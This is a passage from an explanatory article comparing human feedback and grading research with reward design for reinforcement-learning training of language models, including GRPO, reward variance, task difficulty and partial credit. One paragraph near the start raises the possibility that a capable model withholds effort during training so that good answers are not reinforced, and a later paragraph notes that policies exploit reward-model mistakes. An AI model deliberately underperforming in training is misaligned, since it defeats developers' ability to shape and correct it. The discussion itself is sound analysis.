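Now suppose the teacher announces only an A for 85 or more, a B for 60 to 84 and a C for anything lower. The weak student can get a B by working, and will tie with the strong student if the strong student gets one too. The strong student can no longer stay ahead without working, but has about an even chance of getting an A by working. If working doesn't take too much effort, both students will do it.

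The cutoff for an A has to be high enough that the strong student might miss it even after working. If the teacher lowered it to 75, the strong student could guarantee an A by working, and the weak student would finish behind with or without effort. Dubey and Geanakoplos proved that when students' abilities differ widely, the best grading scheme of this type is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are strong students.

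The coarse grades teach neither student anything that exact marks would not. They work by changing the rank a student can gain through effort, so they depend on a learner who cares about rank, finds effort unpleasant and can withhold it. GRPO also judges answers relative to one another, but the policy doesn't weigh the unpleasantness of trying against the pleasure of winning, so exact scores would not make it try less. A capable model might in principle withhold effort by avoiding good answers during training so that training could not reinforce them. Whether models will do this is an open question, but coarser scores are not an obvious remedy.

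### Learning to rely on feedback

Feedback might also do harm without upsetting anyone. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis to explain why some people who got less feedback did worse during practice but better afterwards. In their account, feedback after every attempt guides people towards the right movement, so practice goes well. But people come to rely on the feedback and don't learn to notice their own mistakes, so they perform worse once it stops.

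*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) gives the example of soldiers learning to shoot. A training simulator can report every hit and miss, but on a battlefield, dust and smoke may hide the target. The paper's first experiment gave 48 students feedback on every attempt or every third attempt at a timed arm movement, with a third group that practised less. Two days later, the groups did not differ significantly.

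Winstein and Schmidt found more support for the hypothesis in 1990. According to Kirazci's *Cognitive learning strategies to mimic knowledge of results manipulation* (1998), they taught people to move a lever in a set pattern lasting 800 milliseconds. In their first experiment, people who got feedback on a third of their attempts later did about as well as people who got it every time. In the next two, they gave one group feedback on every attempt at first, then gradually reduced it to a quarter of attempts, so that the group got feedback on an average of half its attempts. This group did better on later tests than people who had always got feedback.

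One of those later tests gave feedback on every attempt. If people did better simply because a test resembled their practice, this test should have favoured the group that practised with more feedback. Its result therefore helps to rule out that explanation for why people who practise with less feedback do better on tests without it.

Researchers can also delay feedback without withholding any. In summary feedback, people make several attempts and then see all the results together. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) tested summaries of 1, 5, 10 and 15 attempts at a movement that was supposed to take 550 milliseconds. They expected a middle length to work best. Longer summaries generally made people less accurate during practice, but two days later, people who had received longer summaries made smaller errors. Everyone had seen a result for every attempt by then, so the difference did not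 come from longer summaries giving less information.

Part of the benefit could come from avoiding overcorrection. If a person's aim is right but their times vary by chance with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, correcting fully for every miss will typically leave their aim off by 50 milliseconds at the end of practice, while correcting for the average of 15 misses will leave it off by only 13. But overcorrection can't easily explain why people with immediate feedback did better during practice.

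### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for the guidance hypothesis is much weaker than its textbook status as a basic principle of motor learning suggests. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) combined the results of 40 studies. Less frequent feedback reduced accuracy by 0.21 standard deviations during practice, but increased it by 0.22 at least a day later. With that later gain, the average person who got less feedback would do better than 59% of people who got it every time.

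Even these small effects may be exaggerated. Marschall and colleagues left out 44 other studies because the articles did not report enough statistics. They could still count how many studies had significant results in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

| When researchers measured performance | Studies in the meta-analysis that supported the hypothesis | Studies left out that supported it |
|---|---|---|
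| During practice | 14 of 25 (56%) | 4 of 43 (9%) |
| Minutes later | 11 of 22 (50%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| At least a day later | 15 of 25 (60%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

Researchers were apparently more likely to publish full statistics when the results agreed with the hypothesis. Adding three studies with no effect would lower the benefit after a day to below 0.20. Marschall and colleagues also describe a 1989 article by Wulf and Schmidt that reported 23 results. Six were significant and only one fitted the predicted pattern, but the article presented that result as support for the hypothesis.

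The benefit of less feedback was larger in experiments with more than 90 practice attempts (0.55 after a day) and in simple laboratory tasks (0.38). Marschall and colleagues found no consistent pattern for sports skills. Golfers and tennis players can see where the ball goes, so they may depend less on what an experimenter tells them. For complex skills, more frequent feedback may even help. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner found in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (1998) that it helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator.

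McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, later combined 75 comparisons from 61 papers, covering 2,228 people. They found that giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or after a delay, and that the effect did not change significantly between those times. A related analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, included missing data obtained from researchers and from measurements of published graphs. The estimated benefit of less frequent feedback was 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and 0.21 after about a day, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

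The experiments were far too small to settle the question. McKay and colleagues' comparisons averaged about 30 people each. If the true benefit is 0.21 standard deviations, an experiment with two groups of 15 has less than a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. It would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance. With groups of 15, a difference must be at least 0.75 standard deviations to be significant, so any experiment that finds a significant benefit will overstate it more than threefold.

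Related research has similar problems. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) re-examined studies of practice methods meant to help people learn by motivating them. They estimated that the studies had an average power of 6%, meaning that they would find a significant effect 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the methods had no effect.

Less frequent feedback may have a small benefit, but nobody has established one. Marschall and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that instructors needn't comment on every attempt, because people seem to learn about as well with less feedback.

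### Leaving small errors alone

Some experimenters report an error only if it exceeds a limit. In a 1988 experiment that Kirazci describes, Sherwood asked people to bend their elbow in 200 milliseconds. One group heard its time after every attempt. A second heard it only when the error exceeded 10 milliseconds (5% of the target), which happened on 54.5% of attempts, and a third only when the error exceeded 20 milliseconds (10%), which happened on 31.4%. On a later test without feedback, the third group was more consistent than the first, but not significantly more accurate.

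In bandwidth, or tolerance-band, feedback, people are told about an error only when it exceeds a limit. They get less feedback, but they can infer from silence that an attempt was good enough. The feedback is therefore coarse near the target and graded further away. If the band is about as wide as a person's chance variation, it also discourages useless corrections for chance errors. Suppose someone's times vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the limit is 20. If their aim is right, they will hear about an error on only 5% of attempts. If their aim is off by 40 milliseconds, they will hear about one 98% of the time.

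Lee and Carnahan (1990) tested whether less frequent feedback was enough to help people learn. They paired each person in a tolerance-band group with a partner, called a yoked control, who got feedback on the same attempts regardless of the partner's own errors. If person A made a large error on the fourth attempt, partner B was also told their own time for that attempt, even if it was perfect. Both got feedback equally often, but only person A could infer from silence that an attempt was close enough. Kirazci reports that the people with tolerance bands were more consistent on the later test, so less frequent feedback alone could not explain their advantage.

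Cauraugh, Chen and Radlo (1993), in *Effects of traditional and reversed bandwidth knowledge of results on motor learning*, added a reversed band, which gave people a number only when their error was small. Forty-eight people made 60 attempts at a timing task and then took a test without feedback. People with either kind of band had less bias in their timing than their partners. Both groups changed their movements after large errors, which people with ordinary bands recognized by getting a number and people with reversed bands by getting none.

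These experiments show that informative silence is better than uninformative silence, but not that a tolerance band is better than feedback on every attempt. The evidence for that is less consistent. Marschall and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen in which 60 people learned golf putting. Those who got feedback on every putt did best during practice, but those with a 10% tolerance band did best on later tests. In Kirazci's own experiment, however, a tolerance band did not produce the expected benefit.

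The informative part of this should carry over to AI training. A developer can treat reward differences smaller than the noise as ties, so that the policy doesn't learn from noise. But the developer has to build the meaning of silence into the reward. The policy will learn that attempts within the band were good if the training program gives them all full marks, but if the program discards them, the policy will learn nothing from them, just like the yoked partners. If people also find it satisfying to hear no complaint, that effect would carry over only to a learner that enjoys success.

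### Could a model come to depend on feedback?

Constant feedback can do the harm that the guidance hypothesis describes only if a learner can detect its own errors and neglects to do so when an easier signal is available. A person has only a few seconds between attempts, and hearing "40 milliseconds too slow" may replace thinking about how the movement felt. By contrast, calculating a gradient update doesn't take time away from anything else the policy could be learning.

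An ordinary policy also can't lean on its last score to correct its next attempt, as a person can. A policy that never sees its scores can benefit from them only through changes to its parameters, and it keeps those changes when the scoring stops. (Dense supervision can make a model forget earlier skills, but that is a different problem.)

The situation is different when a model can read feedback while it works. A model that writes software may run tests after each change and see which ones fail. If it always has tests during training, it might learn to try one change after another until they pass, without learning to check its own reasoning. It could then do badly on a task that has no tests. The guidance hypothesis predicts something similar for people, but we can't tell from experiments on people whether this happens in models.

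It is also unclear whether frequent scores strengthen or weaken a model's own error signal. Some training methods include a second model that learns to predict an answer's score, and each new score gives it another example. More frequent feedback should therefore make this second model better at detecting errors, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for people. But a language model's own judgement of whether its answer is right may not improve unless training rewards that judgement. Schmidt and Shapiro asked some learners to estimate their errors and found some support for a link between this skill and later performance. A developer could likewise ask a model to predict its score before the training program calculates it, and reward accurate predictions.

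## Can a less accurate reward train a language model faster?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues proved that the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy. The speed of training depends on both the order of the rewards and how far apart they are, but accuracy measures only the order.

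Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers a policy tends to write. To estimate it for one prompt, a researcher draws answers from the policy, scores them and averages the squared differences between the scores and their mean. Common answers therefore count for more than rare ones. If a reward model gives 1 to a superb but very unlikely answer and 0.5 to everything else, its reward variance is almost zero despite the large gap between the two scores.

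### Why small gaps slow training

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer, and raising that number makes the answer more probable. Policy-gradient training changes each number in proportion to

π(*y*) × (r(*y*) − average reward)

where π(*y*) is the answer's probability and r(*y*) is its reward. If all the likely answers get nearly equal rewards, the second factor is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely answer may have a reward far from the average, but then the first factor is close to zero. Either way the product is small, so the policy barely changes.

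Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers, whose true qualities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Average true quality therefore starts at 0.5. The table compares three sets of rewards. The gain is the rise in average true quality after a first step of size 1, calculated from the slope at the starting point.

| Rewards, from worst answer to best | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | First-step gain | Gain if divided by the standard deviation |
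|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality: 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.139 | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| Compressed: 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 | 0.001 | 0.093 |
| Misordered: 0, 0.6, 0.3, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.137 | 0.028 | 0.076 |

The misordered rewards swap the ranking of the two middle answers, but their first-step gain is about 27 times that of the compressed rewards. They push the policy strongly toward the best answer and away from the worst, which matters more than the swap.

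Ranking the two best answers in the wrong order would do more damage later in training. If the rewards were 0, 0.3, 1 and 0.6, the first-step gain would still be 25 times that of the compressed rewards. But the policy would eventually settle on the second-best answer, with a quality of 2/3, while the compressed rewards would slowly lead it to the best one.

Razin and colleagues proved a general limit on the speed of training. If V is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

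constant × V^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement and the policy, among other things. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to improvements in true quality as well as in the reward used for training. When reward variance is low, the gradient starts small, but that alone doesn't prove the limit because the gradient could grow quickly. The proof therefore also shows that the gradient changes slowly when variance is low.

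Training can take much longer than the formula's minimum. The compressed rewards equal 0.5 plus 0.03 times the true quality, so training on them takes 33 times as long as training on the true quality, while the formula's minimum is only about ten times as long. High variance doesn't guarantee fast improvement, because a reward model can give answers very different rewards for reasons other than their quality.

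A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow. Another reward model can be wrong about nearly every pair of answers and still produce fast improvement if it scores one good answer far above the rest. With 1,000 possible answers, such a model might order only 0.2% of pairs correctly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models produce fast improvement and others slow, so the theorem doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

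The size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter if a developer uses the reward model to choose answers rather than to train a policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several answers and the program returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards affects which answer is returned, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Can a developer just enlarge the gaps?

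A developer can easily correct a reward model's overall scale by multiplying all its rewards by a constant. It is harder to correct a model that separates the answers to some prompts well but barely separates the answers to others.

GRPO corrects for this by dividing by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. The compressed rewards then do slightly better than the misordered ones, as the last column of the table shows. The gain no longer depends on the size of the gaps, only on how strongly the rewards correlate with true quality. That correlation is 1 for the compressed rewards and about 0.82 for the misordered ones.

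This works only if the small gaps are reliable. If every reward also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average gain from the compressed rewards after division falls from 0.093 to about 0.05, because much of the variation that GRPO enlarges is now error. The gain from the misordered rewards stays at about 0.076. Even an error of 0.01, the same size as the gap between neighbouring rewards, is enough to remove the compressed rewards' advantage.

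*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, halving the reward variance doubles the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the gradient. The experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) are consistent with this. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards improved results when rewards were fine-grained but noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

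Division can also exaggerate differences that are real but trivial. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes language models that recommend lists of items and earn rewards for including items that people had named. If only one list in a group includes a named item, GRPO gives that list the same advantage whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. One training run with this scaling became unstable after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with an added control on length, so the instability is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

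*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to enlarge the gaps. The method maximizes the variance of each group's rewards without changing their average or reversing the order of any two answers. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, it turns the compressed rewards into 0, 0.06, 1 and 1. This makes the variance nearly 1,900 times as large, but the two best answers now tie. The adjusted rewards in a group never take more than three different values, so the method can make rewards less discriminating while increasing their variance.

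With two reward models, the adjusted rewards still trained a policy faster than ordinary GRPO did. The reason isn't obvious, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation anyway. In the four-answer example, the adjusted rewards would slightly reduce the gain after division, from 0.093 to 0.085. Merging similar rewards may have removed some noise, but the experiment doesn't establish this. (Variance can also be entirely spurious, as when *ReDit* (2025) deliberately adds random noise to rewards.)

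### The experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. Because asking people to judge every answer would be expensive, they used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for true quality. They then trained five new reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. The models differed in the share of their training pairs that came from Pythia itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers.

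They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 for half the prompts. This kept every pair of answers in the right order but left almost no gap between them. The table shows the properties of all seven rewards at the start of training.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
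| Trained on 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers scaled each reward to have a variance of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variation was between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, only about 26% was. Most of its variation was between prompts, which doesn't help a policy learn which answer to a given prompt is better.

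The experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with those of the policy's other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation. True quality rose much more slowly with the flattened reward than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs (each about half a pass through the prompts), one of the imperfect reward models did better than the true reward.

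After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. This makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether that movement is in the right direction.

These correlations come from only six reward models, so they are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.83 would run from roughly 0.07 to 0.98. In three further experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation with variance was weaker.

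| Experiment | Variance and true gain | Accuracy on the policy's answers and true gain | Variance averaged with accuracy, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

In the third experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755. Razin and colleagues suggest that these differences were too small for variance to predict much.

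Among the five reward models trained for Pythia-2.8B, those with higher variance were also more accurate on Pythia's answers, so comparing them can't show which property helped. The clearest evidence for variance comes from the flattened reward, which the researchers deliberately weakened. It taught the policy almost nothing on half of the prompts, so it's not very surprising that the policy learned slowly. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it gives less evidence about how often accurate reward models have this problem in practice.

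The advantage of the less accurate rewards was also temporary. In longer training, true quality levelled off sooner than with accurate rewards, and could start to fall as the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes. Policies trained with accurate rewards typically reached a given true quality with less change from the original policy. A developer might therefore prefer a different reward model for a short training run than for a long one.

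### The best reward depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues also used four publicly available reward models to train several policies, first with RLOO and then with GRPO. The table shows the gains in true quality for the three policies they trained with both methods.

| Policy | Method | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
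| Pythia-1B | GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

No reward model was best for every policy. RM-Tulu worked best for training Llama-3.2-1B with RLOO, although it scored 74.5 on a standard accuracy benchmark, compared with 90.9 for GRM-Llama.

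High variance didn't reliably help either. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and its own reward rose the most during training. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers and never produced the largest gain in true quality. For Pythia-1B with GRPO, the largest gain in true quality came from GRM-Gemma, which had the lowest variance of the four.

The researchers did not test the flattened reward with GRPO. GRPO would probably undo most of the flattening, as it did with the timid examiner's marks, so the main result from Pythia-2.8B may not hold with GRPO.

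The best reward depends on what the policy tends to write. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to excellent algebraic proofs, and another only to excellent geometric proofs. A policy that often writes algebraic proofs and almost never geometric ones will get varied rewards from the first and nearly identical rewards from the second, so the first will train it better. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits. Similarly, an exam question can separate the students in one class but not in another.

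### When a decent answer gets in the way

A less accurate reward can also help for a reason largely unrelated to the overall variance. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policies that are much more likely to write a mediocre answer than the best one.

Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the first push toward the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, while the push toward the best answer is only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, crowding out even the best one. The rewards then hardly vary, and training stalls.

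If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 too, the best answer is the only one above average, so the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They assumed that learning one answer has no direct effect on the others. But if the best answer resembles the mediocre one, learning the mediocre answer may help the policy reach the best one. People can also get stuck. In Cashaback and colleagues' reaching experiment, most people climbed the steeper slope to the higher peak, but nine of the 40 settled on the lower one.

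Other mistakes in a reward make little difference. If a bad answer gets a wrong but still below-average score, training will usually discourage it anyway. Shang and colleagues therefore designed a measure of accuracy that ignores such mistakes. They tested it by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers still can't reliably predict which reward model will train a language model best.

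### How difficult should the tasks be?

For pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the policy's chance of passing. It is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. When the variance is zero, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if the marking is perfect.

If a training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update from a prompt is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the directions that favour passing answers and those that favour failing ones. If it does divide, the factor is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this standard deviation to compare three training methods. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO drops any group in which all the answers get the same verdict.

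Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation narrows the lead of medium-difficulty prompts, but they typically still produce larger updates than very easy or very hard ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the division gives too much weight to those extremes. If seven answers out of eight pass, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas every advantage in an evenly split group is +1 or −1. But the seven passes get only +0.38 each, so the update from the whole group is typically still smaller than from an even split.

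A well-known result in psychology and neuroscience seems to recommend easier tasks. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, considered a learner that sorts examples into two categories, such as dots that drift left or right. Its chance of a mistake is

F(−βΔ)

Here Δ is the strength of the evidence, which is larger for easier examples, β is the learner's precision, which improves with training, and F(x) is the area under a bell curve to the left of x. Better precision changes little when an example is very easy, because the learner is already right nearly every time, or when there is almost no evidence, because even a much more precise learner is still close to guessing. It reduces mistakes fastest on examples where βΔ = 1. The error rate is then 15.87%, so accuracy is about 84%, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%.

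The table compares this result with the size of the updates from pass-or-fail rewards. Each value is a percentage of its column's maximum. The policy-gradient columns assume many attempts per prompt and that passing and failing answers differ by the same amount at every level of difficulty.

| Share correct | Policy gradient, no division | Policy gradient, with division | Two-category learner |
|---|---|---|---|
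| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% | 75% |
| 85% | 51% | 71% | 100% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 70% |
| 99% | 4% | 20% | 26% |

The biggest disagreement is at 50%. With two categories, a learner that is right half the time is guessing, and the examples may contain no evidence to learn from. But a policy that solves a difficult mathematics problem in half its attempts is doing better than guessing, and it can learn a lot by comparing its successes with its failures. So the 85% rule doesn't imply that developers should choose prompts that a policy passes 85% of the time.

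Even for two categories, the figure falls to 82% or 75% if the learner's errors follow distributions with more extreme values than a bell curve. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the rule in simulations of two artificial neural networks and a model of how monkeys learn, but they did not test it on people. They also point out that an ideal statistical learner with a perfect memory would learn the same from the same examples in any order, so it would gain nothing from moving from easy examples to hard ones. The benefit of matching difficulty to the learner's current skill comes partly from learning in small steps, which language models also do.

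Some developers now choose prompts according to the policy's current ability. *MMR1* (2025) describes a method that favours prompts with high reward variance and includes a proof that, for a simple policy-gradient method, the expected improvement is at least proportional to that variance. That result complements Razin and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that low variance makes training slow.

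Adding artificial failures doesn't help when the policy already passes a prompt every time. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that adding zero-reward examples to a group of perfect scores can make the advantages as large as a developer likes without improving the policy. The real answers still all have the same reward, so the training signal doesn't distinguish the best one from the rest.

Changing the prompt may work better. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a second language model compare two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If the comparison produced no clear winner, the second model added a requirement to the prompt and a matching criterion to the marking scheme. The policy's average score on tests of following complicated instructions rose from 49.12 to 51.96 with this training, compared with 50.51 after training on fixed prompts. A method that made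 prompts harder without regard to the policy's ability reached 50.24. The published margins of error come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so these differences of a point or two are only suggestive.

The prompts with the most variance aren't always the best ones to emphasise. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO* that a small group of answers often includes the policy's usual solution but misses rarer correct ones. Training then reinforces the usual solution, and the rarer ones can become less likely. They reduce this effect by multiplying each advantage by (1 − pass rate)^γ, which gives less weight to prompts that the policy mostly passes. With γ = 1, the largest GRPO updates come from prompts with a pass rate of about 25% instead of 50%. With their method, the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least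 once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

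## When do graded rewards beat pass-or-fail rewards?

A policy learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards on a task it always fails. A developer can make the task easier so that some attempts succeed, or give partial credit so that attempts closer to success receive a higher reward.

In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit by comparing two sets of rewards for a language model that writes simulation programs for ocean engineers. Given a description of a ship's mooring lines, for example, the model writes a program that builds them in simulation software, runs the analysis and reports the results.

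| What the program achieved | Four levels | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| The format or code is invalid | 0 | 0 |
| The code is valid, but the program crashes or doesn't save usable files | 0.1 | 0 |
| The program runs, but fails an engineering check | 0.4 | 0 |
| The program passes every check | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at one task. Two programs run but simulate the wrong cable, one crashes and one has invalid code. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four an advantage of zero because they all fail. With four reward levels, the average reward is 0.225, so the programs that run get an advantage of +0.175 each, the one that crashes gets −0.125 and the one with invalid code gets −0.225. Xue and colleagues left out the usual division by the standard deviation. The policy becomes more likely to write programs that run, and only those can pass the engineering checks.

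After learning from worked examples, the model completed 46.77% of 665 test tasks. Further training with pass-or-fail rewards left it at 46.47%, while further training with four reward levels raised it to 51.43%. Both versions practised on the same 150 tasks, and a test task counted as complete only if the program passed every check.

With four reward levels, 142 of 438 groups of attempts had unequal rewards, compared with 118 under pass or fail. If these counts describe the same groups, all four programs failed in the extra 24, but at different stages. That seems a small number to explain a gain of five points. But partial credit also changes the advantages in groups where some programs pass. If the rewards are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, each near miss gets an advantage of −0.05, instead of −0.25 under pass or fail, so training discourages it much less.

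The published margins of error come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so another pair of training runs might show a different gap. Most of the improvement was also on familiar kinds of tasks. Four-level training raised the success rate from 80.78% to 88.83% when only the numbers in a familiar procedure changed, but only from 10.69% to 11.25% when the structure changed.

### Partly right answers

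Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small language model (0.8 billion parameters) to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else. Another, called token-F1, measured how many words the model's answer shared with the reference answer.

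| Model's answer | Exact match | Word overlap (token-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 1 | 1 |
| Curie | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pierre Curie | 0 | 0.50 |
| Albert Einstein | 0 | 0 |

Word overlap is a flawed measure of quality. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie", it gives "Pierre Curie" partial credit and "Albert Einstein" none, though both are equally wrong. A third reward used word overlap but gave at least 0.1 to any answer in the right format.

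The researchers trained the model three times with each reward and tested it on seven sets of questions. The table shows the average share of exact matches at the best point in the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% |
| Word overlap | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| Word overlap, at least 0.1 for correct format | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% |

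The exact-match reward produced the fewest exact matches in every run, even though it was the only reward given solely for exact matches. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance (about 4%) of coming last in all three runs. The result also depends on when training stops. In the third and longest run, the exact-match policy eventually reached 31.8% and overtook one of the others, so this reward may just be slow to start.

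Tied groups are a likely cause. Early in training, fewer than 5% of answers were exact matches, and each group had five answers. If all the questions were equally hard, about 79% of groups would contain no exact match and so would tie. The true share must be higher because some questions are harder than others. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often rewards tied, so they couldn't confirm that ties were the cause. They also point out that larger groups might have worked as well as a finer reward. With 16 answers per group, the share with no exact match would fall from 79% to about 47%, again assuming equally hard questions.

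On questions that required several facts, the exact-match policy did about as well as the others when it finished, but it failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% with word overlap and 5.0% with the added minimum. Exact match gives 0 to both unfinished attempts and wrong answers, so finishing earns nothing unless the answer is right.

Rewarding word overlap doesn't always work better than rewarding exact matches. Jayadas and colleagues cite an experiment with larger models in which the policy trained on word overlap stopped giving answers and did worse.

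### Marking each requirement separately

Many requests contain several requirements, such as "write three bullet points, mention Paris and don't use the word *travel*". Pass or fail then ties a response that breaks one rule with a response that breaks them all. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, calculated how often this happens. If an output meets exactly *k* of *K* requirements with probability q_k, pass or fail puts this share of unequal pairs in the right order:

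2q_K(1 − q_K) / (1 − Σq_k²)

Suppose a task has three requirements, and 30% of outputs meet none, 40% meet one, 25% meet two and 5% meet all three. Among pairs of outputs that meet different numbers of requirements, a pass-or-fail reward that requires all three would rank only 14% and give both outputs the same reward in the rest. A score equal to the share of requirements met would rank all of these pairs correctly, assuming that each requirement matters equally and that the judge makes no mistakes.

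In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model makes mistakes as a judge. When they asked it whether a response followed all of its instructions, it accepted 48% of the responses that did and 34% of those that didn't. When they asked about one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that the response had met and 28% of those it hadn't. With these error rates, the average checklist score would be 0.87 for a complete response, 0.58 for one that meets half its requirements and 0.28 for one that meets none. The average score from the single verdict differs by only 0.14 between complete and incomplete responses.

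Averaging also reduces random error. If a judge's mistakes on *K* requirements are independent, the variance they add to the score is at most 1/(4*K*). The benefit is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on every requirement.

The drawback of a checklist is that it gives 0.58 to a response that meets half its requirements, even though the response fails. If only complete responses are useful, this credit is an error. Dash and colleagues proved that a checklist still gives a better training signal than a single verdict if this error is small enough compared with the noise the checklist removes.

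They then trained a model with checklist scores and tested it on instructions a program can check exactly. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2%, or to 85.0% with a larger judge. Checklist quality mattered a great deal. In a shorter training run with the smaller judge, the model reached 82.4% with checklists written by a stronger model, but only 75.1% with checklists it had written itself before training.

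### A middle level that measured mostly noise

In a third experiment, partial credit did not help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, trained a model to translate mathematics problems from English into languages such as French and Thai. They judged each translation by having the model try to solve the translated problem six times. The pass-or-fail reward was 1 if at least one attempt succeeded. The graded reward was 1 if the model solved the translation about as often as the original, 0.5 if noticeably less often, and 0 if never.

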